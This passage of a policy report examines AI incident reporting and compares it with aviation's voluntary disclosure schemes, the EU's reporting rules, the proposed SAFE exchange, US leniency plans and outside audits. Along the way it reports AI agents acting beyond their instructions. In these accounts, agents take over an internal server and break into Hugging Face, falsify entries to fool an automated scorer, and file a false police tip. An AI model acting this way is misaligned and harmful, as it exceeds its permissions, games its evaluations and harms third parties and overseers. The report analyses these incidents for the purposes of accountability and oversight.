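Since 1990 the FAA has also offered leniency to airlines. Under its Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program, an airline that finds it has broken a safety rule can tell the FAA and receive a letter of correction instead of a fine. The airline must report promptly, before the FAA learns of the violation from another source. The violation must be inadvertent and must not call the airline's fitness into question. The airline must stop it immediately and carry out a "comprehensive fix" that the FAA accepts.

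The airline here must identify itself to the FAA, which needs to know whose aircraft to check. In return, the airline can be almost certain what the penalty will be, and the FAA generally keeps the disclosure from the public. An AI company that told a government about a break-in by its agents would be in much the same position.

In March 2007 Southwest Airlines used the programme after finding that it had missed compulsory inspections on 46 of its Boeing 737s. The FAA had ordered airlines to check parts of the fuselage repeatedly for fatigue cracks, which can tear open a pressurised aircraft. The 46 aircraft had made 59,791 flights without these checks since the previous June.

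Southwest had found the error itself and reported it, so up to this point the case suited the programme. But the airline stated in its disclosure that it had stopped the violation when it had not. It kept flying the aircraft for another eight days, on 1,451 more flights, while it caught up with the inspections. It found cracks in at least five of the aircraft.

The FAA supervisor overseeing Southwest's maintenance knew the aircraft were still flying and accepted the disclosure anyway, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. Southwest's liaison with the FAA was a former inspector from the same office. The inspector general described the office's relationship with the airline as overly collaborative and found that the office had repeatedly accepted disclosures of similar violations without making sure the airline had fixed the underlying problem.

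Two inspectors from that office, Bobby Boutris and Douglas Peters, took the matter to Congress. In March 2008, a year after the disclosure and a few weeks before the inspectors testified at a House hearing, the FAA proposed a $10.2 million fine. The agency justified the amount by citing the flights Southwest had made after it knew about the missed inspections. The airline settled for $7.5 million in 2009.

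The reforms focused on the regulator. Under a 2012 law, FAA inspectors must verify that an airline is fixing the underlying cause of a violation it discloses, and that nobody has already found or disclosed a violation with the same cause. A supervisor must then approve the disclosure. The law also bars former inspectors from representing an airline before the FAA for two years after overseeing it, and it created an office to investigate whistleblowers' complaints. The trouble at Southwest continued after these changes. In 2020 the inspector general found that the FAA had let the airline fly dozens of used aircraft for years without confirming that they met FAA standards, although that case was not mainly about self-disclosure.

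An AI regulator that offered leniency would face the same problem of checking whether a violation had stopped. If OpenAI had disclosed its agents' takeover of an internal server to a lenient regulator on 5 July 2026, the regulator would have had to judge whether taking that server offline was an adequate fix. The agents entered Hugging Face on 11 July, so the fix was inadequate. An agency without staff who understood test environments might well have accepted it, as the FAA accepted Southwest's assurance.

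### Europe's duty to report

The European Union requires aviation workers to report safety events and protects those who do. Regulation 376/2014, which has applied since November 2015, covers events that may pose a significant risk to aviation safety, including many in which nobody is hurt. Pilots, engineers, controllers and certain other workers must report these events within 72 hours of becoming aware of them, normally to their employer. The employer then has 72 hours to inform the national authority. If the employer identifies a safety risk, it must also send the authority its preliminary analysis within 30 days and, in principle, its final results within three months.

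In return, an employer may not punish staff over what they report, and it must adopt internal rules for treating honest mistakes fairly. Governments must not bring proceedings over an unintentional breach that they know about only because somebody reported it, although national criminal law can override this. Neither protection covers wilful misconduct or a severe and obvious disregard of risk. Each country must have a body that employees can complain to if their employer breaks these rules.

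Requiring individuals to report would address a weakness in the AI laws, since early warnings can stay with one team, as they did at OpenAI in May. Under a European-style rule, the staff who saw those first signs would have had three days to report them internally, and OpenAI would have found it harder to argue later that "the company" had not known. Protecting staff who report matters as much as requiring them to, because engineers at AI companies have more to fear from their employer than from a regulator. An ASRS-style waiver would do little for them, since they hold no licence that a government could suspend.

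The EU's AI Act adopts only part of this approach. It requires companies to report incidents and protects whistleblowers, but it does not exempt a company from punishment for an incident known only from the company's own report.

### How AI companies differ from airlines

Removing names from reports works for ASRS partly because so many people file them. An anonymous account of a pilot descending too early could come from any of thousands of pilots. But only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models, so an anonymous account of hundreds of agents attacking a platform for sharing AI models would point to one of those companies as soon as the victim went public.

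Removing more detail would protect the company better but make the report less useful. The aviation organisations faced this trade-off in 1976, when they insisted that NASA delete the airline's name and the aircraft's make and model from its data. A report about a badly marked runway is still useful without those details, but a report about an AI agent is much less useful if readers cannot tell which model was involved, what tools it had or how its developer trained it.

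Airlines also share more technology than AI developers do. They fly the same few types of aircraft into the same airports, so one crew's near miss is often a direct warning to other airlines. AI developers build their own models, but they share suppliers. Irregular's misconfigured tests led to break-ins by both Anthropic's and Google's models, and other companies could have used a warning about that fault without knowing anything about either model. Faults in testing services, cloud platforms and common software therefore seem the best candidates for an anonymous reporting system in AI.

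Rivalry is a more serious obstacle in AI because a full incident report may reveal how a model works, but some cooperation is still possible. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* states that every member company has signed an agreement to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and advances in capability. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI among the signatories, but finds the details of how they use the agreement unclear.

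ASRS can also leave accidents out because the NTSB investigates them. The NTSB does not regulate airlines and can demand evidence from them, so a confidential report would not help a pilot who has had an accident. AI has no equivalent investigator. GovAI points out that even the EU's rules did not require an independent investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. If an AI reporting system excluded serious incidents as ASRS does, usually only the company responsible would investigate them.

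### The SAFE proposal

The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) is still a draft. The Open Secure AI Alliance, an industry group hosted by the Linux Foundation, published it for comment on 4 August 2026, and the alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still listed it as a request for comments in September. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia, Red Hat and other members wrote the first version, according to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026). They propose independent governance so that no single company or part of the industry controls the findings.

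Members would report any case in which an AI system gets into someone else's system without authorisation, exposes confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it has no permission. They would also report certain near misses. A company would still have to report a case in which its model believed it was in a simulation, as Anthropic's models did in their tests. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that SAFE offers no formal safe harbour. The alliance is relying on cybersecurity's existing habit of sharing information about threats.

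| | ASRS | SAFE, as proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | NASA, which has no power to punish | An industry alliance, with independent governance planned |
| Who reports | Mostly individuals | Member organisations |
| Is reporting compulsory? | No | For members, but joining is voluntary |
| Deadline | 10 days, to qualify for the waiver | 4 business days for a confidential report |
| Identity | NASA removes it and returns the strip | Removing it is a design principle, with no working system yet |
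| Protection from penalties | The FAA may not use the reports, and it waives penalties under set conditions | None |
| Serious incidents | NASA passes accidents and crimes to investigators | Members report actual break-ins to SAFE itself |
| Evidence | NASA destroys the original report | Members keep prompts, logs, permissions and credentials |
| What the public sees | Anonymous reports and studies | A preliminary report within 30 days "when appropriate", and shared recommendations |

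The alliance cannot easily remedy the lack of protection. It can keep a report confidential, but only a government can promise leniency, as Washington did in 2026 for AI companies that report. The alliance also cannot stop a court from ordering a member to hand over its records. TinyFish (2026), a newsletter that compared the two systems, doubts that companies will report without legal protection or built-in anonymity.

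SAFE's designers also seem to have combined two separate parts of aviation safety, accident investigation and voluntary reporting. The Linux Foundation describes ASRS as a system for analysing and responding to flight accidents, but NASA sends accident reports elsewhere. An Nvidia executive, Justin Boitano, told Axios that the software through which an agent acts could serve as its "flight recorder". In aviation, accident investigators are the main users of flight recorders, while ASRS relies on what people choose to write.

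Aviation has good reason to keep candid reports separate from investigation evidence. Pilots write candidly to NASA because it keeps nothing that could identify them, while investigators need records that identify the aircraft and crew. SAFE would want both candid reports and detailed evidence from the same company. Its evidence rule would still fill a gap, since the American state laws do not require developers to keep an agent's logs. But those logs may contain passwords, private data and details of unrepaired flaws. Experts consulted for *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) warned that reports on AI agents could leak data and that attackers might target the reporting system. If members kept the full logs and gave SAFE only a summary, that risk would be lower, but outsiders would find the summary harder to check.

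A SAFE member can avoid the public reporting deadline by deciding that a public report is not "appropriate". If Google had belonged to SAFE and the 30 days had started when it learned of Gemini's break-ins in late July, its preliminary report would have been due in late August, about three weeks before the Wall Street Journal published the story. But Google could still have decided not to report publicly.

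OpenAI and Anthropic were not members of the alliance when the draft came out, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Its more than 120 members included many businesses that use AI agents or defend against them, and Hugging Face, which co-wrote the draft, had just been a victim. Such members could report what an agent did to their systems, but a developer that had not joined would usually hold the record of why the agent did it.

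## Washington's offer of leniency for AI companies that report

No federal law generally requires AI developers to report dangerous behaviour by their models. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) describes narrower duties that may apply, such as the SEC's four-day rule, state laws on leaked personal data, and federal rules for industries such as healthcare and finance. A company that sees alarming behaviour in a test may not have to report it if there was no data breach, harm to consumers or effect on investors. The Trump administration demanded such reports anyway in October 2026, and by mid-November its advisers were also recommending leniency for companies that come forward.

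### From a demand to an offer

In September 2026 the White House and six frontier developers agreed to an Accord on Super Intelligence, President Trump's preferred term for AI. The administration then set up the Super Intelligence Force, a task force chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, to carry out the accord. Clayton may let industry leaders create their own organisation to set safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026).

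The Force turned to incident reporting within days of its launch, when Anthropic disclosed the false police tip and the visa applications. According to Hoefer, it responded by telling developers to report such incidents "immediately" and to repair any damage promptly. It also warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The Force had no reporting statute to enforce, so compliance depended on how much companies wanted the administration's goodwill.

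The Force held its first formal meeting in mid-October. According to Hoefer, it assigned Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, to work out how AI companies should report hacks and other incidents to federal officials. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* that on 12 November Michael described progress on national reporting standards. Developers had therefore been under orders to report "immediately" for a month while the government was still working out the standards.

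At the November meeting, members also discussed how critical infrastructure providers could report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026). The Force then advised federal agencies to be more lenient with companies that voluntarily report vulnerabilities and incidents in good faith. It also asked for clearer reporting rules with less duplication. The White House followed with a memorandum to the agencies on 7 December.

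### Control incidents

The day after the Force's first meeting, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published voluntary guidance on preparing for and responding to incidents. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) calls it the federal government's most detailed cybersecurity guidance on securing sandboxes, the isolated environments where developers test models.

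The guidance defines a "control incident" as a significant action that an AI agent takes without instructions and that compromises its operator's limits or oversight. This definition depends on what the agent did, while most of California's depends on how much harm followed. When OpenAI's agents took over an internal server in July, nobody was hurt and no outsider lost anything, but the takeover was plainly a control incident. Many near misses that the state laws leave out would also count.

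Other cases are less clear. Nobody told Claude to file real visa applications, but Anthropic had given its models access to the live web, so it is debatable whether Claude got around any limit. The developer also has to judge which events are "significant". And the definition leaves out attacks that a user orders. If a criminal tells an agent to break into a hospital and it obeys, the agent has followed its instructions, however much damage it does.

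A developer that ignores voluntary guidance breaks no law, but a plaintiff could cite the guidance in a lawsuit as evidence of what a careful developer does. That would slightly raise L, a company's loss if its silence comes to light.

Who receives the reports may matter as much as what they cover. CISA works closely with the companies that suffer cyberattacks, and it helped write the guidance, but it has no visible role in the Force (Geller, 2026, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*). Michael's department buys AI systems and uses them in military work. Aviation workers began to report their mistakes in large numbers only when the reports went to an agency that could not punish them, whereas the Force is asking AI companies to report to officials who have just threatened them.

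### What the twelve months mean

Accounts of the administration's plans use "twelve months" to mean two different things, probably because the figure appears in both the November advice and the December memorandum.

In November, the Force urged agencies to offer at least twelve months of "regulatory flexibility" to companies that report in good faith, according to a summary by the think tank CSIS in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

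In December, the twelve months were the period in which agencies were supposed to act. *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months* (Stan, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that agencies are to spend the next twelve months encouraging voluntary reports, and to propose ways of easing the liability that reporting can bring. *White House sends urgent message to private sector over cyber threat information sharing* (The News International, 2026) likewise describes a memorandum that covers the next year. *美, AI 해킹 위협 대응⋯자진 신고 기업 법적 책임 완화 추진* (정, 2026), a South Korean account also based on Bloomberg, treats the twelve months as a deadline for agencies to prepare their measures. That reading fits less well with the instruction to agencies to "immediately review their existing policies and authorities", quoted in *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information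 sharing* (Geller, 2026).

On either reading, the memorandum does not appear to guarantee any company a year without penalties. A company that reported an incident on 8 December would have had to rely on the discretion of whichever agency took up the case. Companies may therefore do better to wait until the agencies publish their terms, so an offer meant to speed up reporting could delay it at first. If an agency took six months to settle its terms and the programme ended after a year, companies would have only six months to report under them.

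### Which companies and penalties the offer covers

According to 정, the memorandum concerns individuals and companies that voluntarily report a cybersecurity vulnerability or incident to help repair the damage or prevent more. It includes incidents that no law requires them to disclose. The company must still fix the vulnerability and strengthen its defences.

The offer less clearly covers a developer whose own agent carried out the attack. CSIS described the November advice as limiting the liability of companies *affected* by AI-driven cyberattacks. LeMagIT's *IA : les États-Unis veulent laisser les modèles jouer en paix* (2026) took it to mean that regulators should not crack down on AI companies whose models carry out such attacks. In a statement quoted by The News International, Clayton described the December memorandum as a message for "the owners and operators of our nation's critical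 infrastructure" and other sectors, which sounds more like the victims than the developers.

Hugging Face would clearly have qualified in July if it had reported the break-in under these terms. OpenAI would have had a good case for leniency over the takeover of its own server, because that incident was on its own systems, and a weaker case over what its agents did to Hugging Face. The false police tip probably falls outside the offer, because filling in a public form is not obviously a cybersecurity incident, and so, probably, does a model deceiving its developer during a test. The memorandum is therefore a poor match for the October guidance, whose definition covers an agent's conduct whether or not it involves hacking.

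The offer can reduce only federal penalties. Merken and Scarcella name two federal bodies that might act against a developer. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company that conceals known weaknesses or misdescribes its safeguards. The Justice Department could argue under fraud, securities or hacking laws that the company recklessly or knowingly allowed its system to commit a crime. Either might agree to be lenient, as far as its statutes allow.

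Companies that report could still face private lawsuits and state action, because a presidential memorandum to federal agencies cannot cancel state laws or take away a victim's right to sue. Alabama could still enforce its subpoena against OpenAI, and it could use a voluntary federal report against the company if it obtained one. A voluntary report also does not replace a compulsory one, so a listed developer would still have to follow the four-day rule, and any large developer would still have to follow California's law.

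A more basic limit on leniency is that a promise to waive penalties is worth no more than the penalties themselves, and few federal penalties clearly apply when an agent breaks into a company without anyone intending it. In October the administration seemed to be moving towards greater liability. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) describes the administration's "embrace of legal liability" as a way to enforce AI safety. Leniency and liability are compatible, and may even depend on each other, if companies that report escape some of the liability that silent companies face. The administration has not yet explained how it would make that distinction.

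### The 2015 information-sharing law

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 already protects some of what companies tell the government and one another about cyberattacks. Companies that follow its procedures are safe from lawsuits over the sharing itself and from antitrust claims for sharing with competitors. Federal and state agencies may not use the shared information to take enforcement action over a company's lawful activities.

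The law covers technical signs of an attack, such as malicious internet addresses or malware samples, and ways to defend against it. OpenAI could probably have relied on the law to share the methods its agents used against Hugging Face. It would have been much less useful for explaining what prompts the agents received, how OpenAI had trained them or why staff let the test continue. The law protects a company only for sharing information, so the company remains liable for the incident itself.

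As of 8 December 2026, the cyber threat-sharing law was due to expire on 11 December. A bill introduced in the House would fund the government until 19 March and also extend the law, according to Matishak (2026), in *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*. The law has lapsed several times in the past two years and survived through short extensions. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, reports that banks, utilities and other industries want its protections to last until 2035. The administration also wants a multi-year renewal.

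The main obstacle has been Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee. He insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Paul will give up the chair when Democrats take control of the Senate in January, which may make a longer renewal easier.

The News International calls the December memorandum a temporary fix in case Congress lets the law expire. The memorandum could replace only part of the law. Federal agencies can promise not to punish a company for what it shares, but they cannot stop its customers from suing or a state from using the information. Constantin warns that without the law, companies' lawyers could veto sharing threat information. The memorandum would probably not reassure those lawyers much, because it would not prevent private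 lawsuits.

### Whether candour needs protection

Supporters of protection argue that companies will not describe their failures frankly if the descriptions can be used to punish them. Evidence from other fields mostly supports them, including the physicians who told researchers they would report more if litigants could not obtain the reports. GovAI adds that several jurisdictions already had AI reporting laws, yet the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, AI firms, government evaluators and the companies that rogue agents breached. On this view, mandates have not produced the information, so governments should at least test whether leniency can.

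Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the law professor Zephyr Teachout are among those who resist shielding AI companies, and there are good reasons to be wary. If a company can escape the consequences of an incident by reporting it, the company has less reason to prevent the next one, and the people it harmed may have to bear the losses. A company that expects exposure anyway could also wait until the last moment to report and still receive leniency. OpenAI's admission in July came after Hugging Face had told the FBI about the attack, so leniency at that point would have given the government very little information that it was not about to get.

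The effect of the protection depends largely on whether it covers the *report* or the *incident*. If it covers only the report, a company is no worse off for having written one, but its victims can still prove their case from other evidence. If it covers the incident, the company is better off than a careful competitor that spent more to avoid having anything to report. Protecting only the report is much easier to defend, but it gives a company less reason to come forward.

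### Designs for a safe harbour

*Confidentiality* is the weakest form of protection, and the three state laws already offer it. It may save a company from embarrassment, but the state that receives the report can still act on it.

A bar on using the report in court goes further, and Congress included one in a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Courts may not admit a company's report as evidence, and plaintiffs may not demand it or the drafts written solely to prepare it. Plaintiffs can still demand the logs, emails and other records that the company would have had anyway. Agencies may not base enforcement on information they obtained solely through the report. This seems a sensible compromise for AI if developers must also preserve their logs. Otherwise, the protected report might be the only detailed account of what happened.

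The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets unusually precise conditions for reducing penalties. A company that discovers its own violation must normally disclose it within 21 days and correct it within 60. If the company found the violation through an audit or a similar system for catching violations, the EPA waives the part of the fine that reflects the seriousness of the offence. Otherwise it reduces that part by 75%. In either case, the EPA can still recover whatever the company saved by breaking the rules. The policy excludes repeat violations and those that caused serious harm, and the company must come forward before the government or another outsider would have found the problem.

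The difference between 75% and 100% leniency rewards companies for looking for problems, which most safe harbours fail to do. The other conditions would also have distinguished fairly well between the AI cases of 2026. Anthropic found its three July incidents by searching its own records and disclosed them within days, so it would have been a strong candidate for full leniency. OpenAI found the Medicare breach through its own review but took at least 29 days to tell Australia, missing the 21-day limit. Its admission about Hugging Face would have failed the requirement to come forward before an outsider found the problem.

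The reported terms of the December memorandum include good faith and repair but no deadline. It is also unclear who would check that the company had made the repair, a check that aviation inspectors have had to make since the Southwest Airlines case.

The worked example shows roughly how much each kind of protection might achieve. Suppose the 10 that a company loses by reporting is made up of 2 in federal penalties, 2 in state penalties, 4 in lawsuits and 2 in lost customers. If it stays silent and somebody finds out, it loses 30. The table adds one protection at a time. The numbers are invented, including the assumption that a bar on using the report in court would halve the cost of lawsuits.

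| Protection | Cost of reporting (D) | Reporting pays if the chance of discovery is above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 33% |
| Federal leniency | 8 | 27% |
| State leniency as well | 6 | 20% |
| A bar on using the report in court as well | 4 | 13% |
| Confidentiality that keeps customers from leaving as well | 2 | 7% |

The memorandum affects only the second row, and only if companies trust it. If a company thinks there is a 50% chance that the agencies will be lenient, D falls to 9 and the threshold to 30%. Publishing precise conditions in advance would therefore be useful, even if those conditions made the leniency less generous.

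In this example, even the full set of protections would not lead the company to report near misses. With a 1% chance of discovery, it would lose 0.3 on average by staying silent, well below the 2 it would lose by reporting. To get those reports, a government would have to require them or find a way for companies to report anonymously, and anonymity is difficult with so few frontier developers.

India's approach is simpler because it separates reporting from penalties. The government's AI governance guidelines, published in November 2025, propose a national database of AI incidents for learning about harm, not punishing those who report it. A company would not have to meet a list of conditions or guess how a particular agency will use its discretion. But the guidelines are not binding, and a database built on trust does not help anyone who wants a company held responsible. Regulators or courts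 would still have to do that with evidence from elsewhere. Wei and Heim also suggest separate systems for learning and accountability.

### Bills in Congress

Congress could settle several of these questions, since it can override state law, limit private lawsuits and create a duty to report. Merken and Scarcella describe two proposals that were before Congress in September.

One bill would require AI companies to report dangerous behaviour by their models, including attempts to evade human oversight. Its sponsor called it a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill". It would go further than any of the state laws because it would cover many near misses. Its usefulness would depend on how it defined an attempt, because models often try to get around restrictions in testing.

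The other proposal, in the Senate, would create a "duty of care" requiring AI companies to show that they had taken reasonable steps to prevent their systems from causing harm. The Secretary of Commerce could demand evidence of their precautions. Although this duty would not require companies to report failures, it could make them more willing to look for them, because a developer that never searched its logs would struggle to show that it had been careful. It could also make reporting riskier, since an incident report might become the first evidence that the precautions had failed. If Congress adopted both proposals, it would have to decide whether the official who receives the reports may also use them to enforce the duty of care.

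## Outside investigators and auditors inside AI companies

Under both reporting laws and promises of leniency, the company describes its own failure, and outsiders can check that description only if they see the company's records. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI let three researchers from METR and Redwood Research examine some of its records, although no law required it to. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to let in an auditor every year.

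### The terms of the inquiry at OpenAI

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) includes the investigators' terms along with their findings. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, of Redwood, was under contract to METR. They reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July, eight days after the company admitted its role, and spent six days at its offices. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, to analyse the records.

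OpenAI set the period for the investigation as 26 June to 13 July. It told the investigators that a model first gained administrator access to an internal software server on 26 June, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face came on 13 July. Almost all the records dated from 7 July or later, which probably explains why some press accounts describe an inquiry into a single week. The period excluded the events of May and the agents' intrusion into more of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

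Within that period, the investigators could answer seven questions. Six concerned the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, any concealment and any collaboration. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the nature of the test had contributed to the misbehaviour. The answer could shift some blame away from OpenAI, because the test's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs are impossible to break into in the intended way. The agreement excluded everything else, including how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the intruders had got, and whether the company's own investigation and planned repairs were adequate.

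OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning, and a copy of the agents' main message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files. The investigators also spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers and could ask for more data, but they could not search the company's systems.

They also could not run the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators could read what the model had done but not test whether it would do the same, or something worse, in other circumstances.

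OpenAI had the right to redact any non-public information except a general description of the inquiry's scope and terms. It removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model, and it allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. The investigators' private report to OpenAI had contained more than a hundred, so they paraphrased some of the others. They wrote that OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. OpenAI also commented on drafts, and in response the investigators corrected errors and changed some of the emphasis and tone.

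### What the investigators added

The investigators' most useful addition was probably a better explanation of why the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had first reported that they did it to steal answers to the test. The investigators found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many had concluded, often correctly, that their task was impossible. To prevent a repeat, a developer should therefore examine how it sets and scores tasks, as well as how securely it stores the answers.

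Forlini had noticed that OpenAI's report left out the agents' prompt, and the inquiry also partly filled that gap. According to Wijk and colleagues, the instructions clearly limited the agents to one specified flaw in each target program. The agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but most of those active on the message board joined in anyway.

About 7% of the transcripts contained entries the agents had deliberately falsified. All the cases the investigators found were small tests of the method, though they could not rule out subtler cases. In the reasoning they read, the agents' deception was always aimed at the automated scorer, not people. That weakens the argument for treating the incident as deception under California's law, because a scorer that grades a test is not obviously part of a developer's controls or monitoring.

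The investigators also checked whether the records OpenAI gave them were complete enough. They took a random sample of 100 messages from the board and searched their transcripts for the agent that wrote each one. They estimated that they had transcripts from the agents responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board, although most of the transcripts had small gaps. They were less sure that the board itself was intact. The agents had gained control of the relevant systems by 19 July, and OpenAI didn't copy the board until 20 July, so the agents might have altered it first. The investigators thought this was unlikely.

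The three investigators had far too much material to read in six days, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models known to have taken part in the attack. It produced well over a thousand pages and made several errors that the investigators did not notice for some time. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reviewing, and once failed to make clear that an agent's conduct was malicious and deceptive. The investigators did not catch it lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

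The investigators' work was not a check of OpenAI's own account. They did not see the company's report before publication, and confirming it was outside their remit. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* credits outside advisers, including the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike, with validating key findings, but those advisers were working for OpenAI.

### How much the limits matter

Critics objected that the inquiry's team was too small, its questions were too narrow, and OpenAI had too much control over the text. Some argued that no other industry would call such an inquiry independent.

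In OpenAI's defence, it gave the investigators much more than it had first agreed to. The original plan was two days on site with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. When the investigators pointed out gaps in this material, OpenAI invited them back twice. It eventually supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simpler and broader search, and let them process data ten times as fast. The company could legally have refused all of this. The investigators called the exercise "an excellent precedent", although they had an interest in encouraging other companies to follow it.

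The extra access helped the investigators answer the agreed questions better, but it did not widen the scope of the inquiry. The narrow scope seems the more serious limitation, because most of the excluded subjects might have made OpenAI itself look bad, not just its agents. Nobody from outside could ask why staff had let a suspicious test continue on 27 June, or on which day the company realised that its agents were responsible. There was a reasonable case for starting with a narrow inquiry, since OpenAI was still investigating and the public wanted basic facts quickly. But such an inquiry is more useful if a fuller one follows, and OpenAI has no duty to allow one.

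An inquiry that begins after a company's public admission also does little to expose failures the company has kept quiet. Investigators can expose more of these when companies agree in advance to give them access. In May 2026, METR published a review of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies had given METR access to their most capable internal models and much non-public information. The review documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR later tested OpenAI's internal monitoring from outside and found gaps, which OpenAI then acted on.

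### Depending on the next invitation

METR avoids one conflict of interest by refusing payment, but it still needs companies to give it access. Wijk and colleagues wrote that they knew their work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this had affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They still stood by their substantive conclusions.

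This pressure can affect even an investigator who cares only about informing the public. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company will have four more incidents worth investigating, and that each inquiry would give the public information worth 10. The investigator has a 90% chance of being invited to each. Publishing an embarrassing detail now would give the public information worth 5 but reduce those chances to 70%. The expected loss is 4 × 10 × 0.2 = 8, which is more than the 5 gained, so the investigator has reason to leave the detail out. The expected loss grows with the number of future inquiries, and a group that specialises in this work expects many.

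The effect on what investigators ask is harder to see, because a group may never propose a question it expects the company to refuse, and readers see only the final list. One clue in this case is the list of questions for such investigations that METR published on 28 July, the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI. The inquiry did not cover three subjects on that list: whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something more harmful, and how the behaviour had arisen in training. It is unclear whether METR asked for them.

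Investigators could reduce the problem by publishing both the terms a company accepted and the requests it refused. Developers could also commit to outside inquiries before an incident, when neither side knows how embarrassing the findings will be.

### The Illinois audit

Illinois is the first state to require outside audits of large AI developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. Legislators had planned to start in 2027 but allowed another year, according to The X Radio.

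The developer chooses the auditor and may pay for the work, but the payment cannot depend on the result. Neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor must also have experience employing or contracting experts in frontier model safety.

The law entitles the auditor to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of the developer's published safety documents. The developer may require the auditor to read these materials on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. These limits protect trade secrets and security, but they would make large-scale analysis like the METR team's difficult unless the developer also supplied the computing tools.

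The auditor must describe any material departures from the law's requirements, assess the developer's internal controls, and list the people and methods involved. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send that copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The text from the Illinois General Assembly lets those two offices request access to the report, but apparently still with redactions. If so, the state would have to rely on the developer's judgement about what to leave out.

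The audit also may not cover incident reports. Latham & Watkins describe it as an audit of compliance with the act, but the bill limits it to the section on safety frameworks, and the duty to report incidents is in a separate section. Another provision suggests that legislators may have intended a broader audit. It lets developers follow an equivalent federal law instead, but only if that law requires audits of both risk assessments and incident reporting.

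Even on the narrow reading, an auditor could learn a good deal about how a company handles failures, because the company's framework must cover its response to critical safety incidents. An auditor examining OpenAI's handling of the alert on 27 June would have checked whether staff followed the written procedure, and staff could easily have followed a vague one.

An auditor can give a company reason to report its failures without finding every hidden one. In the worked example, reporting became the better choice once the chance of discovery, q, passed one in three. If journalists, victims and employees together have a 10% chance of exposing a failure, an auditor with an independent 26% chance of finding it and making it public would raise q to just above one in three. But a yearly audit could easily come too late to help the people affected, and it might miss an incident if the company had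 already deleted the logs, which the state laws do not require it to keep.

Qualified auditors may be scarce at first. Latham & Watkins expects few candidates, because financial auditors may not understand AI safety and safety researchers may lack audit experience or the necessary independence. But Representative Daniel Didech, the bill's sponsor in the Illinois House, told The X Radio that small specialist firms and the large international accounting firms could do the work.

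An Illinois auditor still has some reason to please the developer, which can hire a different auditor the following year. But the developer must hire one, so dismissing a critical auditor does not end outside scrutiny the way declining to invite METR would. A small pool of auditors might reduce the pressure to please the developer by giving it fewer alternatives, although it would also make each large client more important to an auditing firm.

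### California's registered auditors and voluntary verifiers

California chose not to require audits. Its two bills on outside checks, AB 1405 and SB 813, became law on 9 September 2026 (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026; GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026).

From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 allows only auditors on a state register to offer or carry out the AI audits it covers. Auditors may not seek a job with a client during the audit, or accept work if a financial or business relationship could reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. An earlier version of the bill would also have barred them from working for a client for twelve months before and after an audit, but the official summary of the final version includes no such fixed period.

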